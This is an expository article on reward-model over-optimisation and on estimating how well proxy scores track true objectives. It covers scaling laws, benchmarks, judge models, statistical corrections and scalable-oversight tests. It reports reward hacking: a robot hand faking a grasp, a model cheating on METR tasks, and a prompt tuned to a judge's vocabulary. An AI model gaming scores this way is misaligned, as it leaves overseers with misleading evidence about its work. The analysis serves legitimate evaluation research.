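KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same gold score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score available at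 a given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

OpenAI reports from its own practice that, in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning at a divergence of about 3.2 nats. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because the best-of-64 system visited many more websites, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimisation method.

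The curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), the language model GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat human-written ones. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only cause.

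Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them. If they cover the distance d in k equal stages, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning curve implies an extra gain of β · d · ln k. The new comparisons would then reduce the loss due to β but not the loss due to α. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

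All of these curves use a model's judgements as the true score. The gold model in the OpenAI experiments is a proxy for people, and people can be wrong about whether an answer serves their purpose. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the "true" score came from the same viewers, the hand would be scored as successful. The gold and proxy models also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share errors that people would not make, and the curves would then understate the harm from optimising a proxy.

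### The effect of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that they all improved. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't change it, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

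Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what N comparisons can achieve. In their model every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suit any given prompt. The largest possible gain is then

σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pN))).

The first part of the minimum is the familiar limit from the KL divergence. The second comes from counting the answers compared. N comparisons involve at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN suit the prompt, and they give the policy no information about the value of any others. The policy's gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of the best of those 2pN answers, and the expected maximum of m normal variables is at most σ√(2 ln m).

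The limit rises very slowly with N. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since a KL divergence much above ln(pN) can't raise the limit further. Aouad and colleagues prove that some sets of comparisons allow a gain close to the limit, even if the labels are noisy.

The proof explains a ceiling on the gain but not the decline that follows it. The proof's proxy is the expected true value given the comparisons, so it needs no further decoding, and a larger KL budget can never lower the average true value. Over-optimisation requires a reward model with systematic errors. Real reward models also generalise from one answer to similar ones, which the proof's model represents only through p.

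Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased N from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, and recorded the peak gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln N) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √N and 57.1% for a line in N.

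But a line in ln N explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy give little reason to prefer the square root. This is because √(ln N) and ln N are almost straight-line functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root predicted significantly better. When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%, and ln N fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments establish the practical point that returns diminish sharply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

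### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on such comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. Later researchers tested the idea with many more reward models.

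*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model was trained on them.

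They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average score of their chosen answers on these tests. Higher scores on *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark, likewise went with larger best-of-n gains in mathematics and coding.

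A correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is less useful to developers than it sounds, because they don't choose between very good and very bad ones. If the two quantities were jointly normal, their correlation among the top tenth of reward models would be 0.59. Selection lowers the correlation among a chatbot's answers in the same way.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same chatbot with 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. The worst reward models gave worse results, but suitable ones with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chatbot's average to about 60.

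Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. They had been built from a different version of the underlying language model than the chatbot, or trained on a different mix of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own chatbot instead of using the top-ranked model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that, among top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One possible reason is that developers had begun to optimise for the benchmark, which is itself a proxy and can become less informative when people optimise for it. Malik and colleagues also see a hint of such optimisation. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed fairly closely among reward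 models they trained themselves, but less closely among other developers' models.

### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the result of reinforcement learning also depends on their spacing. If a reward model gives A, B and C in the three-answer example scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, it ranks every pair correctly. Yet training on these scores with a KL penalty at λ = 0.03 raises the average true value only from 0.748 to 0.751, because scores this close together barely change the probabilities of the answers. The original, flawed scores raise it to 0.88 at the same λ.

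The developer could rescale the scores or lower λ, and then the accurate reward model would lead to A every time while the flawed one led to C. But if the reward model separates answers widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others, no single scaling factor suits both kinds of prompt.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the current policy's answers to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if its score is above the policy's average and less likely if it is below, so answers with nearly equal scores leave the policy almost unchanged.

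The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast if it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The proof of this second result assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted separately, which simplifies how a real language model works.

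Reward variance also depends on the policy. The same reward model may give widely varying scores to one chatbot's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. This could help explain why Malik and colleagues found that the match between reward model and chatbot mattered, though they didn't test this explanation.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. That fits the finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

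Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the chatbot's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth ranked answers in the same order as the gold model but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variances.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
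|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold order, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. The gain's correlation with accuracy was −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the chatbot's own answers and −0.51 when it was measured on other answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. Early in training, training on some proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner, and the gold score sometimes fell.

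These correlations come from six reward models, and with six points the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. Ranking the five trained models by variance also gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. Only the squeezed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, separates the two properties. The experiment confirms that low variance can hold training back, but it doesn't show how often this happens with reward models trained in the ordinary way.

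A second experiment with public reward models showed the opposite failure. The reward model with the highest variance for every chatbot produced the largest gain in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the "gold" score, which came from another reward model as in the first experiment, didn't rise to match.

### Optimising weights, selections and prompts

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can also optimise the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares both methods with best-of-n selection and finds that none of the three is safer in general.

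The comparison uses an artificial example with five possible outputs and an initial average true value of 0.31. One proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, poor outputs. Flexible reweighting, which represents changes to the weights, first raises the average true value to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Selection raises it to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. A restricted form of reweighting, which represents prompts, leaves it at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the worst output.

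The other proxy overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, the restricted method greatly lowers the true value, which ends at 0.04 while the proxy score ends at 0.87. Reweighting and selection also lower the true value from the start. The restriction helped only when it kept the method from reaching the overrated output.

A policy's distance from the starting policy doesn't determine how much the proxy overstates its true value either. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats moves away from the one overrated output, and a policy with a divergence of only 0.013 nats moves towards it. The proxy overstates the second policy's true value by more, 0.40 against 0.15. KL divergence does limit how much the average of M − G can change. If M − G always lies in an interval of width w, its average can change by at most w · √(KL/2). A limit on the length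 of a prompt gives no such guarantee, because one short instruction can change nearly every answer.

All these figures come from calculations, and Wahi ran no new experiments with language models. The paper also cites one case from production, in which an automated judge checked a system's explanations of defects. After a revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate (M) rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the precision with which the system identified defects (the measured part of G) didn't change.

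### Why the gap between proxy and truth depends on units

Wahi measures how much a proxy overstates quality with the signed proxy gap,

average of M − average of G.

In the three-answer example, the gap is 0.552 − 0.748 = −0.196 under the reference policy and 0.64 − 0.4 = +0.24 if the chatbot always gives C. This change of sign depends on the scale of the scores, so it isn't a reliable warning. Adding 0.26 to every score changes no decision but makes the gap positive under the reference policy too.

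Subtracting the reference policy's gap removes the effect of such a constant but not the effect of rescaling the scores. Moving from the reference policy to "always A" changes the gap by −0.084, but by +0.052 if the developers multiply every score by three. The proxy then seems to become more misleading as the chatbot gets better, although the ranking of the answers is the same.

The gap is meaningful once the scores are converted to predictions of G in G's units. The straight line fitted to the reference policy's answers does this, and the gap is then zero under the reference policy, about −0.01 for "always A" and +0.53 for "always C". But the developers need gold labels to fit the line, and a different set of labelled answers would give a different line. Wahi recommends also reporting the two averages separately, because readers can't tell from the gap alone whether M rose or G fell.

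The sign of the gap also depends on how a paper defines it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as true value minus proxy score, so a positive gap means the proxy score is lower than the true value.

### Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. To solve each one, a model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The share of problems solved is a proxy for the ability to write correct software. Both a pass and a failure can be misleading about that ability, even though tests that a program either passes or fails seem to avoid the weaknesses of a learned reward model.

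In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests than a random sample. For the full set, the audit therefore shows only that at least 82 problems, or about 16%, have faulty tests.

A failed test is weak evidence of a wrong answer when the test may be faulty. Suppose a model writes a correct solution 60% of the time, and the test rejects half of the correct solutions along with all the wrong ones. The model then fails 70% of the time, and 43% of those failures are correct solutions.

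OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Together, faulty tests and this prior exposure can reverse a ranking. If the tests for 16% of the problems reject half of all correct solutions, a flawless programmer scores 92%. A model that has memorized solutions the tests accept could score higher, even if it is worse at new problems. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale, where the differences between models are small.

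OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. If every model fails the broken tasks, a difference of 10 percentage points on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 on the full benchmark, and the order of the models stays the same. If some models pass broken tasks by guessing what the tests expect, the order can change too. The percentage of broken tasks isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so an analyst needs each model's score on the sound tasks alone.

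### Three readings of one time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

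The highest value is over 23 times the lowest. The estimate can only rise if cheated tasks count as successes and only fall if they count as failures. The spread is large because the time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, where a few changed results can move the 50% point a long way. METR had warned in May that its tasks do not support reliable measurements above 16 hours, so only the lowest of the three values is within the usable range.

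The value to assign when a model cheats depends on the true objective. If the objective is how often the model will do a job as asked, cheating should count as failure, because the work remains undone. If the objective is what the model is capable of, counting cheating as failure may set the value too low, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success doesn't measure capability either, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. An evaluator could repeat those tasks with the shortcut closed off and observe directly whether the model completes them.

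## How can informativeness be estimated when the true objective cannot be observed?

An evaluator can get a gold label by repeating a task with the shortcut blocked. But gold labels cost money, and for some objectives nobody can supply any. An analyst then has to replace the missing labels with assumptions, and the fewer labels the analyst has, the more the estimate depends on those assumptions.

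### A few gold labels

Suppose a company has scored 100,000 of its chatbot's answers with a reward model and has paid experts to label 200 of them, chosen at random. The average of the 100,000 scores is precise but may be biased, while the average of the 200 labels is unbiased but imprecise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

estimate = average M over all answers − average of (M − G) over the labelled answers.

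The 2023 paper calls the correction the "rectifier". If the average score is 0.70 and the reward model overrates the labelled answers by 0.10 on average, the estimate of the true average is 0.60. This estimate is unbiased however bad the reward model is, because any average error in the scores enters both the average score and the correction, and cancels. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for averages and call it the "difference estimator". The paper extends the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

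With so many scores, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled answers and depends on how much M − G varies among them. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for G and 0.3 for M − G, the 95% interval shrinks from ±0.069 with labels alone to ±0.042.

This version is sensitive to the scale of the scores. In the three-answer example, under the reference policy, it cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.8. If the developers multiplied every score by five, it would need about twice as many labels as ignoring the scores altogether, although the scores would be just as informative. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the scores a weight w:

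estimate = average G over the labelled answers + w · (average M over all answers − average M over the labelled answers).

With n labels and unlimited scores, the variance of this estimate is the variance of G − wM, divided by n. It is smallest when w is the slope of the best straight line for predicting G from M, and it then equals (1 − ρ²) times the variance from labels alone. The analyst therefore needs fewer labels by a factor of

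1 / (1 − ρ²),

which is about 1.3 for ρ = 0.5, 2.0 for ρ = 0.7 and 5.3 for ρ = 0.9. In the three-answer example it is 8.2.

The number of labels saved depends on ρ², so a proxy that ranks answers backwards saves as many as one that ranks them correctly, if the correlations are of the same strength. The chatbot trained with a weak KL penalty (λ = 0.005) gives A 48% of the time, C 52% of the time and almost never B. Among its answers, M and G have a correlation of −1, and using the scores with a weight of −25 gives an almost perfect estimate of the true average. Training on these same scores pushed the chatbot towards C, so a proxy that is harmful for improving a policy can still be excellent for measuring it.

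The labels must also come from the policy under study. If the analyst combined this chatbot's scores with labels from the reference policy, the estimate would be 0.748 + 2.05 × (0.630 − 0.552) = 0.91, but the true average is 0.64. The original method has extensions for some kinds of distribution shift, but they can't correct for answers that the labelled policy never gives.

### When labels are very scarce

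The *PPI++* paper promises intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". That guarantee holds for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what happens in small ones, where the analyst has to estimate the weight w from the same few labels. For normally distributed data and unlimited scores, the method beats labels alone only if the correlation is larger than

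1 / √(n − 2).

The correlation has to exceed 0.10 with 102 labels and 0.24 with 20 labels. Using the same labels to choose w and to compute the estimate can also introduce bias and make the intervals too narrow. The usual remedy is to split the labels in half, choose w on one half, apply it to the other, and swap the halves. With 20 labels, splitting raises the required correlation to 0.35.

An analyst with 20 labels can't easily check whether the proxy meets this requirement. Even if M and G were unrelated, their correlation in a sample of 20 would exceed 0.24 in absolute value about 30% of the time. Mani and colleagues therefore advise analysts to state in advance how accurate they think the proxy is and to choose the method accordingly. In one of their examples with yes-or-no labels, no method is best across the whole range of plausible accuracies at n = 20, but the tuned method is best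 across the whole range at n = 50.

### Judges that are no better than the model they judge

Many developers now use one language model to judge another's answers, with the judge's verdict as the proxy and an expert's verdict as the gold label. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study how many expert labels such a judge can save. In their setting, each answer is either right or wrong, the judge passes or fails it, and experts label a random sample. They prove that no unbiased estimator based on these data has a lower variance than the tuned estimator above, so none can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

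Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half the labels, however many answers it judges.

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, so both make equally many mistakes. The judge must then fail one correct answer for every wrong answer it catches, so only half of its "fail" verdicts are right. Even if it catches every wrong answer, it fails 20% of all answers and ρ² is only 0.44. At that value, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 180 expert labels alone.

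A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes at most a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the largest possible saving is a factor of 2/ε, so a tenfold saving requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That may be realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The theorem is meant for tasks where checking and producing an answer are about equally hard, such as multiple-choice questions, where the judge has to work out the answer itself.

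Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, they replaced the official answers with a judge model's answers. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses to the same prompt, the saving with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving. It then slightly exceeded a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models that were as good as the judge or better. The models in these experiments are now old, but the theorem applies to any new model that is at least as good as its judge.

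A judge can agree with experts often without being useful. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are right, and a judge passes 95% of answers at random. It agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time and gets the overall pass rate right, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs, so they don't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

Uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, one model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks a model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama 3 70B as the judge, with 79% accuracy on MMLU, strongly altered the ranking of the ten best models on that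 benchmark.

### Noisy labels and unrepresentative samples

Experts make mistakes too, and random mistakes in the labels make a proxy look worse than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. Suppose each label is G plus a random error that is unrelated to G and to M, and let κ be the reliability of the labels, meaning the share of their variance that comes from G. The correlation r between the proxy and the labels is then ρ · √κ, so

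ρ = r / √κ.

If two experts with equally large, independent errors score the same answers, the correlation between their scores estimates κ. If κ is 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.6 between the proxy and the labels gives an estimated correlation of 0.6/√0.5 = 0.85 between the proxy and the true objective. Spearman's full formula also corrects for noise in the proxy, but a developer who intends to use the proxy with its noise should leave that correction out.

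The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate. With 100 labelled answers, the 95% interval for the measured correlation of 0.6 runs from 0.46 to 0.71. After correction, it runs from 0.65 to 1.01, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1, and this interval does not account for the uncertainty about κ.

A larger problem is that experts may share a bias. If both overrate confident answers, their agreement partly reflects that bias, so κ is too high. A reward model that learned from similar people may also have the bias. Its errors then correlate with the errors in the labels, so r is too high as well. The corrected figure then measures how well the proxy tracks the experts' shared opinion, which may differ from G.

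The choice of cases to label also changes the correlation. Labelling only high-scoring answers lowers it, just as selection does: for normal data, a correlation of 0.9 drops to 0.78 in the top half. Labelling only extremes has the opposite effect. A proxy with ρ = 0.5 shows a correlation of 0.72 when the sample consists of the top and bottom tenths by score. The statistical name for the first case is restriction of range, and its usual correction is

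ρ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of M among all answers divided by its standard deviation in the sample. For the top half u is 1.66, and the formula turns 0.78 back into 0.90.

The formula assumes that the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, describes the labelled and unlabelled answers. The three-answer example violates this assumption. The correlation is 1 in a sample without C and −1 in a sample of A and C, the answers that score above 0.6. The formula leaves both values unchanged, but the correlation under the reference policy is 0.94.

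### Several proxies and no gold labels

Three proxies can reveal how good each of them is without a single gold label, provided that their errors are independent. Put G and the proxies in standard units and write

M₁ = ρ₁G + e₁, M₂ = ρ₂G + e₂, M₃ = ρ₃G + e₃,

where the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are uncorrelated with G and with one another. The only thing any two proxies have in common is G, so the correlation between the first two is r₁₂ = ρ₁ρ₂, and similarly r₁₃ = ρ₁ρ₃ and r₂₃ = ρ₂ρ₃. Multiplying the first two of these correlations gives ρ₁² · ρ₂ρ₃, and dividing by the third leaves

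ρ₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃.

For example, correlations of 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35 give ρ₁² = 0.64, so the first proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the unobserved objective. The formula doesn't determine the sign of this correlation, because the proxies would have the same correlations with one another if all three measured −G.

The result is badly wrong if the proxies share an error. Suppose three reward models each have a correlation of 0.5 with G, but all of them reward a confident tone, which raises their pairwise correlations to 0.6. The formula gives ρ₁² = 0.6 × 0.6/0.6 = 0.6, so each appears to have a correlation of 0.77 with G. The table compares these reward models with three equally good proxies whose errors are independent.

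| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation of each proxy with G | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between any two proxies | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with G according to the formula | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| True correlation of the average of three with G | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| True correlation of the average of very many with G | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The proxies with the shared error look much better, but their average is worse because averaging removes only the errors that differ between them. A fourth proxy allows a partial check. If the errors are independent, r₁₂ · r₃₄, r₁₃ · r₂₄ and r₁₄ · r₂₃ must all be equal, so unequal products would show that some of the proxies share an error. But if all four share it to the same degree, every correlation is 0.6, so the products are equal and the check misses the shared error.

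For categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", the usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. They assume that each case has a hidden true category and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label to cases of each category. Once we know the true category, one rater's label tells us nothing more about another's. The estimation goes back and forth between two steps:

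1. Start with a guess about the true categories, such as the majority vote, and estimate how often each rater confuses one category with another.
2. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each category for every case, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and return to the first step until the results stop changing.

Like the three-proxy formula, this method can give wrong estimates when errors are correlated. Suppose two categories are equally common and each rater makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If every pair among three raters agrees 82% of the time, the method gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each rater, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But raters who are right only 70% of the time can also agree 82% of the time if they tend to make the same mistakes, and the estimate would still be 90%. An accuracy of 10% fits the data equally well, so an analyst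 has to rule it out by assuming that raters do better than chance.

### How often do language-model judges make the same mistakes?

Two studies from 2026 measured how far the errors of language-model judges overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the verdicts of nine judges with gold labels and finds an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two judges. The study converts this into an effective number of independent judges, using a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average error correlation of c it is

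k / (1 + (k − 1) · c),

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

All nine judges were right on 29% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so a unanimous verdict could have been wrong up to 15% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set. About half of the mistakes on the items that every judge got wrong came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items, and a majority vote can't correct a bias that all the judges share.

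*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, for ten open-weight judges on 1,133 pairs of answers from RewardBench. This makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges that differed in model family, prompt style or training run still shared errors, so choosing varied judges helped less than one might expect. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

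As the number of judges grows, the effective number approaches 1/c. Any number of judges of the same kind could therefore be equivalent to at most about 4.9 independent ones in the second study and 2.6 in the first. The effective number describes the precision of an average. It is only a rough guide to the strength of a unanimous verdict, which depends on how often all the judges fail together.

Both studies needed gold labels to measure the shared errors. Without them, an analyst can't tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they are wrong in the same way. A few hundred gold labels may be more useful than another ten judges, because the analyst can use them to measure how much the panel's errors overlap on similar cases.

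### Inferring an objective from behaviour

With one proxy and no gold labels, even these estimates are impossible, because the scores 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 are compatible with any true values for A, B and C. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an analyst can't learn the true values from behaviour alone, such as which answers users choose, even if the analyst knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

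They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Suppose a user always chooses answer A. At least three descriptions fit:

- The user values the answers as in our table and picks the best.
- The user values them in the opposite order and always picks the worst.
- The user doesn't care and picks A out of habit.

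Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner would ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. The choice matters for anyone who wants to help the user, because a program that adopted the second description and maximised the reversed values would give C every time. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy such a program follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

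Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the user's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. A planner and a reward function together produce that behaviour, so any program for the pair must be nearly as long, say at least 980 bits. But it takes very little extra code, say 20 bits, to turn the behaviour into "no preferences, and a habit of doing exactly this". This absurd description therefore needs at most 1,020 bits, which is within 40 bits of the shortest possible one.

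A sensible description might still be the most probable, because it might be the shortest, and 40 bits is a large difference under a simplicity rule that halves a description's probability for every extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible description is much longer, because it has to specify the exact size of every human bias and because people disagree about what counts as a bias. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in a 2019 reply, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. If a person's behaviour results from preferences and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour may well work by computing those two things, in which case the sensible description is barely longer than that program.

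The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, so the reply has some force. The reply is less effective against the reversed description, in which the user wants the opposite and always fails to get it. That description adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so the two are nearly the same length, and the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter. To rule out the reversed description with any confidence, we have to assume that people usually do somewhat better than chance at getting what they want.

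Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and don't think their result makes the problem hopeless, since people judge one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Reward models also depend on a normative assumption, which is that a rater comparing two answers usually prefers the better one and otherwise errs at random. If raters systematically prefer a confident tone, the analyst can't tell from the comparisons whether they want that tone or are mistakenly swayed by it. Asking them helps only if the analyst assumes that their replies are sincere and well considered, because the replies are also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

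### Certifying a large amount of mutual information

Even an analyst who has gold labels can't prove that a proxy carries a very large amount of information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N pairs of observations, here a score and a gold label for each answer, and returns a figure that the true mutual information exceeds with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50 this figure will, with a probability of at least 96%, be no higher than

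2 ln N + 5 nats.

This is about 27 bits for 1,000 labels and 47 bits for a million.

The proof relies on rare outcomes that a sample can't reveal. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so any lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose one distribution has an enormous number of rare outcomes and another has far fewer, roughly N² up to a constant, all equally likely. A sample of size N from either will contain hardly any repeats, for the same reason that a small group of people seldom includes two with the same birthday. The two samples therefore look alike, but the second distribution has an entropy of only about 2 ln N, so a method that is valid for every distribution can't certify more than about that much entropy from either sample.

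The limit hardly matters for an ordinary numerical score, because even a score with a correlation of 0.99 carries only 2.8 bits if the data are normal. It matters when M and G are rich descriptions. Suppose G consists of 200 independent yes-or-no properties of an answer, each with even odds, and M reports all of them correctly. The mutual information is 200 bits, and certifying it without assumptions would take about 10²⁹ labels. Yet if 300 labels all match M, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that M is wrong about fewer than 1% of answers. The analyst can't certify how varied G is, but can easily check M's accuracy on the distribution that supplied the labels. Testing accuracy directly is therefore usually more useful than estimating the mutual information.

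McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier proof that a popular neural-network method could measure mutual information accurately from a manageable sample. They suggest estimating the two entropies in H(G) − H(G|M) separately. This gave realistic values in their experiments, but the result could be too high or too low, because each entropy estimate tends to be too high and the errors may not cancel.

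### Tests in which experts know the answer

Researchers can simulate an unobservable G by using questions that experts can answer and hiding those answers from everyone else. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the AI system's ability lies between that of the evaluators and that of the experts. The evaluators judge the system's answers with whatever help the researchers want to test, and the researchers then use the experts' answers to check how often the evaluators were right.

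In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people discuss difficult exam and reading questions with an unreliable chatbot. With its help, people did better than the chatbot alone and substantially better than they did on their own. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models that had read a story argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

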